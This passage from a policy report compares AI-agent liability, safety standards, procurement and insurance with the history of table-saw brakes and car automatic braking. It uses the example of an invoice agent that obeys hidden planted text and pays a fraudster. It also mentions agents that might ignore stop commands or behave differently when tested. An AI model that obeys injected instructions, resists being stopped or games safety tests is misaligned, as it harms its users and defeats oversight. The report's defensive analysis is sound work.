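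Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, wants strict liability. According to Stanciuc, he told Bloomberg that an agent might commit an act for which a person could be prosecuted, and nobody would be responsible under current law. He argues, in part, that negligence law penalises a company only for omitting a precaution somebody can identify. If nobody yet knows how to make a powerful model reliably safe, a developer could take every known precaution, release the model and pay nothing for the harm. Under strict liability, the developer would have to account for that harm when deciding whether to release the model.

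Ramakrishnan's main objection is that developers receive only part of the benefit their models create. Suppose an agent earns its developer $10 million, brings other people $30 million in benefits they did not pay for, and causes $15 million of harm. Releasing it leaves society $25 million better off. But a developer that had to pay for all the harm would lose $5 million, so it would not release the agent. The objection is persuasive for models that help many people for free, but much less so for an invoice agent, whose customers pay for most of the benefit they get.

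Dean Ball, a policy writer who advised the Trump White House on AI in 2025, doubts that lawsuits should steer design. That year, Ball proposed a scheme in which private bodies licensed by the government would set standards, and developers that met them would be protected from tort claims over their customers' misuse. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) calls this kind of bargain a carrot because it offers immunity in exchange for outside audits and disclosure. The saw cases give Ball some support, because juries reached opposite conclusions about similar saws without a brake, years after the saws were sold. But immunity removes the money a company could expect to save on claims by adding safeguards, so a developer certified under a weak standard would have less reason to add them than before.

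### What Europe's new rules cover

The European Union has settled by legislation that software, including AI systems, is a product. Its Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused harm, but does not have to show that the developer was careless. Developers cannot exclude this liability through contract terms.

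The directive also makes claims easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right.

None of this would help a European wholesaler, because only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, damaged property or lost data. The directive excludes property used solely for work and data used professionally. It also does not cover purely financial loss or breaches of privacy. Someone might have a claim if an agent on their home computer deleted their family photographs, but a firm that paid a fraudster or had its confidential prices leaked would not.

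Each member state must write the directive into its own law by 9 December 2026. An individual generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company, so if a country is late, people there will have to rely mainly on its existing law, which may not treat software as a product.

A second European law would have fitted the wholesaler better. The European Commission's 2022 proposal for an AI Liability Directive dealt with claims based on fault, for any type of victim and any type of loss that national law compensates, and it would have let courts presume in some cases that the fault had caused the harm. The Commission withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, while the centre-right replied that the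 AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, was enough. Some of the disagreement concerns harm during testing, before a product is on the market at all, according to Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

### What Congress is considering

In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report that the SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft in the US House, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. They call this liability regime ambitious. It would cover people who are poorly protected under current law. The Philadelphia police had no contract with Anthropic and suffered no physical damage, but they were plainly a third party. The wholesaler may not be one, since it chose to use the agent. If the agent had sent one customer's prices to another, the first customer would have a much better claim than the wholesaler.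 The bill's wording could still change.

Other proposals also focus on harm to third parties. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). According to Stanciuc, developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. A Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make both developers and operators liable when agents hack into other people's systems (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). The main federal hacking law currently requires proof of intent, which is hard to show when no person chose the target.

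The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, uses product liability. The text published by the Senate Judiciary Committee defines an AI system as a product. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that an injured person could rely on a reasonable alternative design or argue that the existing design was "manifestly unreasonable". The bill would answer nationwide the question *Garcia* left open, but Congress has not passed it.

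### Why companies may not expect to pay

Even a generous liability rule will lead a company to change its product only if the company expects claims. Many people harmed by an agent will never make a claim because they will not know that an agent was involved, just as the Philadelphia police did not know until Anthropic contacted them.

Other losses are too small to sue over. Suppose the same flaw in an agent costs 2,000 businesses $20,000 each. Their combined loss is $40 million, many times the likely cost of building an approval step. But if a case with expert witnesses costs $200,000, no single business has reason to bring one. They could share the cost in a class action, a lawsuit on behalf of everyone affected, unless their contracts force each of them into private arbitration. A model state law from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced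 AI, would ban such clauses and allow class actions over catastrophic harm, but a $20,000 loss would probably not qualify.

Liability gives a company too little reason to prevent very large losses, because the company cannot pay out more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $50 million runs a risk of 1 in 1,000 each year of causing $1 billion of harm. The expected harm is $1 million a year, but the developer can lose at most $50 million, so its expected liability is only $50,000 a year. A safeguard that removed the risk for $200,000 a year would prevent far more harm than it cost, but the developer would lose money by buying it. Strict liability does not fix this, though compulsory insurance might if insurers priced the risk well.

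Weil proposes making companies pay before a disaster happens. When an agent causes a modest loss but could easily have caused a disaster, the court would add punitive damages for the harm the company could not have paid for. If 100 such near misses happen for every $1 billion disaster, punitive damages of $9.5 million for each would cover the $950 million that would otherwise go unpaid. American courts would struggle to award that much for a small loss. They normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless behaviour, and the Supreme Court has said that awards of ten or more times the actual loss will rarely be constitutional.

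Responsibility also splits between companies. The model developer can say that the product maker should have added an approval step, and the product maker can say that the model should have ignored the planted text or that the wholesaler should have set a payment limit. Each may be partly right. Under joint and several liability, an injured outsider can collect the whole sum from any company that shares the blame and leave the companies to divide the cost, which helps the outsider when one company is bankrupt. The Institute for Law & AI recommends this rule for harm involving AI systems.

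Companies can undo that division through indemnity clauses, in which one company agrees to cover the other's liability. A large developer could require one from every small business that builds on its model. The developer would then have little reason to improve the model, and the small business would carry the risk even though it could not retrain it. The Future of Life Institute proposes voiding such clauses and treating the developer as the manufacturer unless someone else has altered the model substantially and unforeseeably. According to the National Law Review, the AI LEAD Act would also shift responsibility toward developers by letting a deployer ask to be dismissed from a case if the developer is available and solvent.

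Liability can even discourage a company from looking for problems. A developer that tests its agent and finds that it obeys one planted instruction in 50 has created strong evidence for the wholesaler's lawyers to use against it. Ryobi's own documents on the price of a brake did not help its defense in the Anderson trial. Ramakrishnan calls liability on its own "in certain respects perverse" because it has this effect while the public depends on developers to discover these risks, and concludes that advance regulation is urgently needed.

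*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) is more hopeful, arguing from examples in nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity that thorough safety documentation reduces a responsible developer's exposure to liability. A record of good test results can protect a company, but a record of a known weakness that nobody fixed can increase its exposure. A company that suspects its results would be bad therefore has the strongest reason not to run the test.

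### How logs and published safeguards could help

Good records would make several steps of the wholesaler's case easier to prove. An activity log would show that the agent read the hidden text, changed the account number and paid without asking anyone. It could also show how carefully the clerk handled earlier approval requests, which would help establish whether the clerk would have caught the fraud if asked to approve this payment. That evidence could instead help the product maker, which would certainly tell the jury if the clerk had approved 4,000 requests in a row within two seconds each.

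A company's published description of its safeguards can help people who sue its competitors. If a company documents that its agent pauses before paying a new account, a rival cannot easily claim that such a pause is impractical. Published test results would supply the missing probability of harm in the Learned Hand test. *Liability Rules and Standards*, from NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, says more broadly that information about AI systems makes it easier to bring cases, and that companies benefit from knowing which practices they can defend.

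Companies choose what to record and publish. Legally requiring them to keep logs for agents that can move money would help with this problem, particularly if a court could hold missing logs against them. The Future of Life Institute's model product liability law lists human control mechanisms, security protocols and testing before release among the factors a court should consider when deciding whether a product is defective. Under that law, a developer with no approval step and no test results would start at a disadvantage.

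### What would show that liability is changing products

An approval step added after a lawsuit is weak evidence that liability prompted it, because the company might have added it anyway. The evidence would be stronger if a court held one maker liable for an unapproved payment and rivals that had not been sued then changed their defaults within a few months. The rivals' internal documents, which might be disclosed in later cases, could show whether their lawyers had asked for the change.

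The European directive allows a cleaner comparison because, from December 2026, it exposes developers to claims over individuals' personal data but not over a business's money or files. Researchers could repeat the AI Agent Index's count in 2027 and 2028 to see whether safeguards against deleting files spread faster in consumer agents than in business ones. They would have to compare rates of change, since consumer agents already had more built-in guardrails at the end of 2025. Developers that sell the same software worldwide might change it everywhere, which would hide any difference between Europe and America.

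Changes to companies' contracts after the first big judgment are also worth watching. If companies respond by lowering their damage caps, lengthening their warnings and demanding more indemnities, but still let their agents pay new accounts without asking for confirmation, liability will have changed who bears the loss without reducing the risk of fraud.

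## Voluntary standards and binding rules

Courts judge a product after somebody has been hurt, while a safety standard sets out beforehand what the product has to do. Some standards are law, but most are voluntary. An industry or standards body writes the voluntary ones, and companies follow them because shops and customers expect it. American saw makers have had a voluntary standard since 1971. It led them to redesign the blade guard, but the committee that votes on the standard twice rejected the brake.

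### Who writes the saw standard

In 2007 UL revised its standard to require a modular blade guard on new table saws from January 2010. On older saws, the cover over the blade, the plate behind it and the barbed teeth that resist kickback formed a single unit, so a woodworker who took off the cover to cut a groove lost all three. With the modular guard, the user can remove the cover and leave a riving knife in place behind the blade. The Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Table Saw Update 2019* (2019) reports that virtually every saw sold in the United States had the new guard by the deadline. It also quotes a lower estimate from the Power Tool Institute, that 80 percent of bench saws sold in 2017 had the guard, but only 33 percent of contractor saws and 25 percent of cabinet saws.

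Under the current procedures of UL's standards organisation, ULSE (2025), anyone may propose a change, but only members of a technical committee may vote on it. ULSE sorts members into eight groups by interest, including manufacturers, suppliers and retailers, testing organisations, government and consumers. No group may fill more than half the seats, and ULSE tries to keep each to a third. A proposal passes if most members return a ballot and at least two-thirds of the votes, excluding abstentions, are in favour.

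Opponents therefore need just over a third of the votes to block a change. If all 21 members of a committee vote, eight can stop a proposal. Manufacturers could hold up to ten of the seats.

In February 2015 UL held a vote on a proposal to add AIM to the standard. The test was much like the one in the later federal proposal, but with a limit of 4 millimetres. According to CPSC, seven members voted for it and 14 against. UL tried again in February 2016, with a phase-in that treated cabinet, contractor and bench saws differently. Paul, an engineer at the Commission, wrote to UL in support and called the phase-in reasonable because makers of bench saws might need more time (Paul 2016). That proposal lost by 12 votes to five.

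Neither proposal won even a simple majority, so the two-thirds requirement did not decide either ballot. Manufacturers objected to putting AIM in the standard at all, and some opponents thought the requirements were not developed enough. The second objection had some merit. Notes of a UL working group in CPSC (2011) show that the Power Tool Institute disputed both SawStop's accident data and the Commission's, and that the group had not yet decided whether it knew enough about how fast hands approach a blade. UL (2015) later recommended testing at one metre per second but warned that some injuries probably happen at higher speeds. But by 2016, UL had spent five years on the question, and SawStop had been selling a bench saw with the brake for a year.

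Members did approve the rest of the 2016 proposal, which adopted an international standard with essentially the same guard requirements as before. Manufacturers were already making saws that met that standard. In 2017 UL published its test for the depth of a cut as a recommended practice, which companies need not follow. In January 2025 a task group met to discuss a possible new proposal on AIM, according to CPSC's *UL TC 0745* (2025).

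By law, the Commission may not issue a binding rule if companies largely follow a voluntary standard that is likely to reduce the risk adequately. The case for requiring the brake therefore depended partly on how well the new guards worked.

### Whether the new guards work

The Commission's study of injuries in 2017 made the guards look remarkably good:

| | Saws made with the older guard | Saws made with the modular guard |
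|---|---|---|
| Injuries treated in emergency departments | 17,800 | 3,200 |
| Saws in use | about 2.9 million | 3.9 million |
| Injuries per 10,000 saws | 60.8 | 8.2 |
| Investigated injuries in which the guard was off | 91 of 102 | 22 of 25 |

These rates differ by a factor of about 7.4, and the Commission later gave the figure as 7.19. Staff could not identify the original guard on the saws involved in another 5,200 injuries.

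The flat national injury estimates suggest the opposite. Staff fitted a straight line to the estimates for 2010 to 2021, and the slope had a p-value of 0.44. This means that if injuries had no underlying trend, chance alone would produce a slope at least this steep 44 percent of the time.

A sevenfold difference in risk should have been easy to see in the injury estimates. Suppose every saw had the older guard in 2010 and 3.9 million out of 6.9 million had the modular one by 2017. If the modular guard cut the risk to a seventh, yearly injuries should have fallen by nearly half, from 30,100 to about 15,500. The estimate for 2017 was 31,300, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 25,800 to 36,700. But the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a small improvement. If the new saws were about 18 percent safer than the old ones, injuries would have fallen by only 10 percent by 2017, which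 could easily go undetected.

Both findings could be correct if different people own the two types of saw. For example, when everyone has an old saw, 1,000 careful owners might have one injury a year between them and 1,000 careless owners might have seven. If the careful owners then buy new saws and the new guard makes no difference, the old saws will cause seven times as many injuries as the new ones, but the total will still be eight. The study did not record how cautious people were or how many hours they used their saws.

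People may also have used their saws more as the economy recovered after 2010, which would hide some of the benefit of a better guard. The Commission did not account for changes in use. But use per saw would have had to almost double to hide a fall of nearly half.

Some of the sevenfold difference may come from how saws and injuries were counted. In 2023 the Commission estimated that 8.2 million saws had been in use in 2017, rather than 6.9 million. If the extra saws all had the older guard, the ratio falls to about five. If all 5,200 injuries with an unidentified guard also happened on modular saws, the ratio falls below two. Both assumptions are extreme, but they show how much the result depends on numbers that staff did not know.

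A better guard might achieve little because people remove guards. In a 2015 survey, 80 percent of respondents said that some circumstances require removing the guard, and 14 percent said they never used it. But removal does not explain why saws sold with the new guard had fewer injuries. Among people who got hurt, the guard was off about equally often on both types of saw.

Estimates of how often the guard was off also vary. In the 2017 study, it was off in 89 percent of injuries, while the National Consumers League's *Table Saw Fact Sheet 2025* (2025) gives about two-thirds. In the accidents on modular saws that the Power Tool Institute analysed, just over half of the users had removed the guard. All these figures leave out people who kept the guard on and never had an accident.

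In 2019 staff admitted that they could not explain the conflict. They recommended surveying saw owners alongside a new study of injuries, to compare injured and uninjured users. The survey would have cost at least $1 million and could have been finished in the 2021 fiscal year. The 2023 proposal instead relied on three more years of injury estimates. Skipping the survey was a poor way to save money on a rule that the Commission expected to be worth more than $1 billion a year, because it left the industry's best objection not fully answered.

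The Power Tool Institute argues that the guards are working and that the benefits will take decades to show fully. Some cabinet saws last 50 years, so older guards may still be in use in 2060. The institute finds that average yearly injuries were 9.3 percent lower in 2016–2021 than in 2002–2006, and its surveys of accidents suggest that saws with the modular guard are 3.5 times safer. The industry has an even better argument if the Commission's study is right. Once every saw had the modular guard, emergency departments would treat about 5,700 blade injuries a year instead of 26,500, even if no saw had a brake.

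The 9.3 percent fall is weak evidence for this. In the Commission's figures for blade injuries, most of the decline came between 2004 and 2010, when few saws in use had the new guard. The decline stopped just as saws with the guard were becoming common. Slow replacement of older saws cannot explain why it stopped, since more than half the saws in use had the new guard by 2017. The guards probably help a little, but the evidence does not support a sevenfold improvement.

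### A promise that twenty carmakers kept

Carmakers did much better with a voluntary promise. Automatic emergency braking uses sensors to detect an imminent crash and applies the brakes if the driver does not. In 2016, twenty carmakers agreed to fit it to at least 95 percent of their lighter cars and trucks by the production year ending in August 2023. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, brokered the agreement together with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by car insurers.

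Automakers moved at different speeds to fulfill their pledge on automatic emergency braking. NHTSA's *10 automakers equipped most of their 2018 vehicles with automatic emergency braking* reported that ten companies had put the feature in more than half of their vehicles by August 2018. Two years later, ten had fulfilled the pledge but five were still below half, according to IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020). All twenty automakers met the deadline. IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023) shows that General Motors went from 73 to 98 percent in the last year and Porsche from 70 to 96 percent.

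The companies reported these figures themselves, and some buyers would have got the feature without a promise. But General Motors provides some evidence that the promise mattered. In 2023 it fitted automatic braking to only 6 percent of its heaviest pickups and vans, for which the deadline was two years later. Based on earlier research in which such systems halved rear-end crashes, IIHS forecast that the agreement would prevent 42,000 crashes and 20,000 injuries by 2025.

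The promise set a low standard. In tests at 12 and 25 miles per hour, a car passed if it slowed by 10 miles per hour in one test or by 5 in both. It did not have to avoid the crash or detect pedestrians.

In May 2024, NHTSA issued a binding rule that went much further, after Congress had ordered one in 2021 (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*). From September 2029, new cars must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles per hour and detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. NHTSA estimated that this would save at least 360 lives a year. Carmakers had willingly fitted a basic version of the technology, but their trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, asked a federal appeals court to review the rule. The case has been on hold since February 2025, and in March 2026 the government said it was preparing a proposal to give carmakers two more years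 to comply.

Carmakers had several advantages over saw makers. Competing suppliers sold automatic braking, so no single patent owner could set the terms. The system uses brakes that every car already has and costs little relative to the car, while a saw brake would have more than doubled the price of the cheapest saws. IIHS and Consumer Reports also gave cars credit for automatic braking in their ratings, so buyers could easily see which cars had it.

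The carmakers all made the same promise, so none had to raise its costs alone. SawStop accused saw makers of using the same kind of coordination to keep the brake off the market. The carmakers' agreement also involved a regulator that could plausibly issue a rule if they failed. Saw makers had little reason to fear a rule while the Commission took eight years to reach its first formal step.

A similar promise could work for some safeguards on AI agents. Several developers already sell agents with a stop control or an approval step before payments, and these features are cheap to copy and benefit customers. A promise to sign web requests is less likely to work, because signing can get an agent blocked and a developer that quietly broke the promise might win customers, so a legal duty to sign requests is easier to justify.

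### What applies to agents in December 2026

NIST, the US standards agency, has begun work on agents. In January 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public how to secure them, and in February it launched an initiative on agent standards. NIST's cybersecurity centre also proposed a project on identity and authorisation, which concerns how an agent proves what it is and what it may do. The wholesaler could eventually learn from this work how to give its invoice agent a separate login. But NIST's guidance is voluntary for private companies, so the product maker would not have to support one.

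The Internet Engineering Task Force, which wrote the standard for signed web requests, also has a group working on how websites can verify bots. UL has a committee for UL 3115, a safety standard for AI-based products in general. CPSC's *UL 3115* (2026) lists a June meeting at which Commission staff were to hear an overview of the standard. Both standards are voluntary.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring safeguards by name. Its high-risk category covers uses such as screening job applicants and scoring people's credit, along with AI in regulated products such as medical devices. High-risk systems must record events automatically, resist attempts at manipulation, and let a person interrupt them with a stop button or something similar. An amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into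 Force* (2026).

An agent that pays a wholesaler's invoices is probably not high-risk, so these duties would not apply to it. They would apply if the same firm used an agent to choose which job applicants to interview. Even then, the Act does not specify how quickly the agent must stop. European standards bodies are writing technical standards to fill in such details, and a company that follows the official ones is presumed to comply.

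The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI. Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

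The Accord has named companies and a deadline, as the carmakers' promise did, but the carmakers also promised a feature on 95 percent of vehicles and agreed on a test for it. Under the Accord, a company could hire an auditor on time and still sell an agent that nobody can stop. The January standards could prevent this if they covered products as well as internal controls.

Congress has three main proposals before it, all described by Hashim and colleagues. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models:

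- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so it would not require any particular safeguard.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. A regulator might ask for safeguards before approving one, but the bill's main requirement is the approval itself.
- The SAFE AI Act, besides its liability clause, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. These powers concern models and their developers, not the settings of an agent. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027 they would begin in the middle of 2028.

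All three proposals focus on the companies that build the most capable models. The wholesaler's risk depends at least as much on the product maker, which may be a small firm that has never trained a model. Even if all three became law, the wholesaler could still buy an invoice agent with no approval step, payment limit or stop control.

### A sample standard for stopping an agent

A stop control is a good candidate for a first binding standard. It is useful whatever has gone wrong, a tester can measure whether it works, and some agents in the AI Agent Index had none documented. A short standard might read:

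1. **Scope.** This standard applies to any agent that can make payments, send messages, or change data outside a sandbox without a person confirming each action.
2. **Result.** After an authorised person gives the stop command, the agent may start at most one more outside action, and none after five seconds.
3. **Reach.** The command must stop every task the agent has started or scheduled, including work it has passed to other agents. It must not stop unrelated agents.
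4. **Restart.** The agent must stay stopped until a person restarts it. The product must show that person which actions the agent completed and which it left unfinished.

The second clause limits actions as well as time because a fast agent can do a lot of damage before it stops. Suppose the wholesaler's agent can send two payments a second, each capped at $2,000. A five-second limit would allow ten more payments, or $20,000, while a limit of one more action would hold the loss to $2,000.

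To test a product, a laboratory would connect it to an imitation bank and mail server that record the time of every request. It would give the agent a long queue of invoices, send the stop command at a random moment, and check what arrived afterwards. It would do this 300 times and allow no failures. A product that failed one time in 100 would have only about a 5 percent chance of passing:

(1 − 0.01)^300 ≈ 0.05

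The laboratory would then run 300 trials with many tasks going at once, because a stop control that works on a quiet system may fail on a busy one. For the last 300 trials, it would replace the language model with a simple program that ignores every request to stop and keeps sending payments. These trials would test whether the control still works when planted text has taken over the model. At one minute each, all 900 trials would take 15 hours on one machine.

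A developer could pass the test by cutting the agent's network connection, cancelling its credentials or holding its requests in a queue that a person can freeze. Telling the model to stop would not be enough. A regulator should try the test on leading products before setting its numerical limits, since a five-second limit may be too strict for some and longer than necessary for others.

The standard would not help a company where nobody notices the problem or knows who is allowed to stop the agent. ISACA's poll suggests that many companies are unprepared. The deployer would need a separate duty to name someone with that authority and to rehearse a stop, perhaps twice a year.

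### Products that change after the test

A saw stays more or less as the factory built it, but an AI agent's maker may update it every week, and the company that supplies its model may change the model too. An agent's certificate could therefore be out of date within a month.

This matters less for the stop control than for other safeguards. The stop control test includes a model that refuses to stop, so a new model should not affect the result much, and the developer would only have to repeat the test after changing the software around the model. But each new model may respond differently to the same email containing planted instructions, so the developer would have to test resistance to such instructions before each release and publish the result for the exact version on sale.

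Standards change slowly. ULSE allows one to two months for a ballot, followed by another round if anyone objects. The modular guard became mandatory under UL's standard about three years after the revision that introduced it, and the federal braking rule gives carmakers more than five years to comply. A wait that long makes sense when factories need new tools, but six months might be enough for a software feature that several competitors already sell.

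### Tests that companies can game

Companies may design a product to pass the test rather than to prevent the harm. The 2017 draft of the saw rule had a loophole that could have allowed this. It measured the test finger's speed in the "radial" direction, towards the centre of the blade. Bosch pointed out that a manufacturer could read this literally and bring the finger in at an angle that produced a shallow cut or none. The Consumer Product Safety Commission agreed and rewrote the test so that the finger moved level with the table towards the front of the blade.

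Bosch also worried that a test finger made of the wrong material might trigger the brake more easily than a real one. The Commission replied that the material hardly mattered, because the brake responds mainly to the circuit attached to the finger. It still let testers design their own finger, so that the rule would not exclude saws that detect a hand with optical or heat sensors. This kind of freedom helps new technology but gives a company more chances to find an easy test.

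Software can cheat more directly by behaving differently during a test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution only while the test was running. An agent might respond to the stop command faster when it is connected to a test bank than to a real one. A regulator could make this harder by buying products anonymously, testing them through ordinary accounts and varying the details of each test.

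An official test for planted instructions would need to keep some of its emails secret. If developers had the full set, they could train a model to refuse the instructions in those emails but leave it vulnerable to others. Any free practice set would have to use different emails.

### Rules that outlive their numbers

A numerical requirement that is demanding when a regulator sets it may soon become easy to meet. By the time the last carmakers had fitted a system that could slow a car by 10 miles per hour, NHTSA was proposing that cars avoid crashes entirely at speeds up to 50 miles per hour. Similarly, a team of hundreds of agents might later replace an agent that makes one payment at a time, and "one more action" from each could together cause a serious loss. The standard would then have to set a limit for the whole team.

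Legislators could put the duty in the law and leave the numbers to a technical standard, as the EU does. The law would require that a person be able to stop the agent promptly, and the standard would define "promptly" and how to test it. Experts can revise a standard without waiting for a legislature. But this hands much of the decision to a committee, and the saw committee voted against the brake twice. Committees can also be late, and delays in writing the European standards were one reason the EU postponed the high-risk duties.

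The law should therefore give the committee a deadline and require the regulator to set the numbers itself if the committee misses it. The regulator should also be able to reject a standard that is too weak. ULSE's consumer category of committee members is for people who buy or use a product, but an agent can also harm people who do neither, such as the Philadelphia police. They need a voting representative on the committee, and probably funding to attend, which ULSE already offers to consumers, academics and officials who ask for it.

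## Procurement and insurance

Large buyers can refuse to buy products that lack a safeguard, and insurers can refuse to cover those products, without waiting for a regulator or a committee to require the safeguard. Buyers and insurers have both influenced which table saws people use at work.

### Who buys saws with a brake

The federal proposal covered saws sold to consumers, because the Consumer Product Safety Commission has no authority over industrial use. Yet ENR's *Safety Commission Drops Planned Consumer Table Saw Rule* reports that major contractors widely require saws with AIM, while smaller contractors and home woodworkers have not followed. ENR gives no figures, but an older sales figure offers some support. When SawStop had sold only 2,000 industrial-grade saws, it put its share of the industrial market at 10 percent, according to LAist's *Making the Case for a Safer Table Saw*,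 a republished NPR report. Judge Agee later put SawStop's share of all table saws at less than 1 percent.

Businesses have a financial reason to behave differently from hobbyists because they pay for workers' compensation insurance, which covers medical bills and part of lost wages. If medical bills and lost work make up 31 percent of the harm from contractor saws, as the Commission estimated for blade injuries overall, the brake would save about $1,600 of these costs over the life of one saw, more than the $531 to $1,376 it costs. An employer who paid these costs would gain from buying it even without considering workers' pain. The estimate is rough, because workers' compensation replaces only some of the lost wages, while a saw in a busy workshop probably injures more people than the average saw.

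An employer pays for a claim mainly through later premiums. Insurers multiply the standard premium by an experience modification, or e-mod, which compares a firm's past claims with those of similar firms. Suppose a small builder pays $20,000 a year and one bad injury raises its e-mod from 1.0 to 1.2 for three years. The injury would then cost the builder $12,000 in extra premiums. Someone who buys a $139 saw for their garage doesn't face these premium increases.

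### Insurers that help pay for the brake

Some insurers pay part of the price of a safer saw. PACE, an insurance pool for public schools and colleges in Oregon, pays 75 percent of the cost of one SawStop for districts with fewer than 1,000 students. It pays half for medium-sized districts and 34 percent for the largest, which can claim for up to three saws. SawStop's contractor saws start at $1,999, so a small district could get one for about $500, less than the cheapest ordinary contractor saw.

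Each school must take its old saw out of service, whereas the federal proposal covered only new saws. The school must also promise to keep the SawStop's guards in place and use them whenever appropriate. This condition is sensible because PACE's *SawStop Questions* (2024) reports that inspectors were finding more SawStops with the blade guard and spreader removed. Some users may have thought the brake made guards unnecessary, though the number would also rise because schools owned more SawStops.

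Missouri Employers Mutual's *Saw Safety Equipment Saves Employee's Finger* describes a builder, Scott Gann, who bought SawStop saws with help from a grant. In late 2018 an employee touched the blade while cutting trim, but he didn't need to go to the emergency room and missed no work. The insurer chose to publicise this case, but its reason for funding such equipment is clear from its claims data. Employees miss an average of 48 working days after an amputation, and a claim of this type can exceed $50,000. Missouri Employers Mutual offers policyholders up to $10,000 a year in matching funds for approved safety equipment, and in 2025 it extended the programme to six other states.

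Ohio has the best evidence that such grants reduce injuries, although its programme covers many kinds of equipment. Wurzelbacher, Bertke and colleagues (2023) report in *Safety Intervention Grant Programs Can Be Effective in Preventing Workplace Injuries* that claims fell by 66 percent among the employees affected. Ohio's state insurer then quadrupled the annual budget and began paying three dollars for every dollar from the employer. It has since given $75 million to more than 2,500 employers. Some of the 66 percent drop may be luck, because firms that apply after an unusually bad year would probably have had fewer claims the next year anyway.

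Premium discounts seem to do less to encourage a particular device. Washington State takes 10 to 40 percent off the base rate for small firms with no compensable claims over three years, according to the Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Earning the Claim-Free Discount*. At the Commission's injury rate for contractor saws, a firm with three ordinary saws has about a 92 percent chance of going three years without a blade injury, so most such firms would get the discount without buying a brake. One contributor to WOODWEB's *Sawstop Stories* (2014) asked an insurer about a discount for a SawStop and was told that the saw "only looks good on your policy". This is one anecdote, but a small insurer may well have too few saw claims to calculate a separate price.

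Insurers also put pressure on manufacturers. In 2015, one saw maker told consultants working for the Consumer Product Safety Commission that it did not consider UL's standard voluntary, partly because it could not get product liability insurance without complying. Such an insurance requirement gives a voluntary standard considerable force, but only for the features the standard includes. UL's committee had rejected active injury mitigation (AIM), so a company could satisfy this insurer with a modular blade guard and no brake.

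### Writing a safeguard into a contract

Suppose a hospital group wants to buy an invoice agent for $200,000 a year. Its contract could require the agent to hold every payment to a new bank account until a named employee confirms it. The supplier would have to provide test results for the exact version on sale and repeat the tests whenever it changes the model. The group could send harmless fake invoices at unannounced times to check that the agent still holds the payments. If the agent failed, the group could withhold a tenth of the annual fee until the supplier fixed it, and cancel the contract after a second failure.

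The audit and the penalty matter because a supplier can easily claim on a questionnaire to have a safeguard it lacks. The penalty must also cost the supplier more than the safeguard would. A supplier that would lose $20,000 for failing the audit has good reason to maintain an approval step that costs $5,000 a year, but little reason to do so if the hospital can claim only $500. A supplier that lies to the US government about meeting a contract can owe three times the government's loss under the False Claims Act.

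The wholesaler could ask for the same clause, but at $500 a month it has little chance of getting it. It may still benefit if the supplier finds it easier to build one version for everybody. In 2023, detailed activity logs helped the State Department discover hackers in its email. Microsoft included these logs only in more expensive subscriptions, but after government pressure it agreed to give them to many more customers at no extra charge.

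A software safeguard can spread from large buyers to small ones more cheaply than a saw brake could spread from contractors to hobbyists. But software companies can reserve a safeguard for their most expensive plan, as Microsoft did. A large buyer that wants to help smaller ones could ask vendors to turn the safeguard on by default in every version.

### What public buyers and large companies ask for

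The White House budget office issued general rules for federal agencies in two memoranda in April 2025. One of them, M-25-21, covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a main basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, monitor them, and provide human oversight. Where practicable, the systems must also have a fail-safe to reduce the risk of significant harm. These requirements resemble approval steps and stop controls, but the memorandum does not define a test for either. An agent that only pays invoices would probably not count as high-impact.

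The companion memorandum on purchasing, M-25-22, directs agencies to include contract terms on matters such as data use, ownership, switching suppliers and monitoring performance. A third memorandum, M-26-04, issued in December 2025, requires the language models that agencies buy to meet principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. It covers what a model writes rather than which accounts an agent can access.

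Cloud services that handle federal data also generally need authorisation through FedRAMP, the government's security review programme. Its requirements include restricted access and activity logs, two of the safeguards an agent needs. But FedRAMP assesses the security of the cloud service as a whole. An authorised service could still host an agent that pays a fraudster without asking its owner, because the agent would be using access the owner had properly granted.

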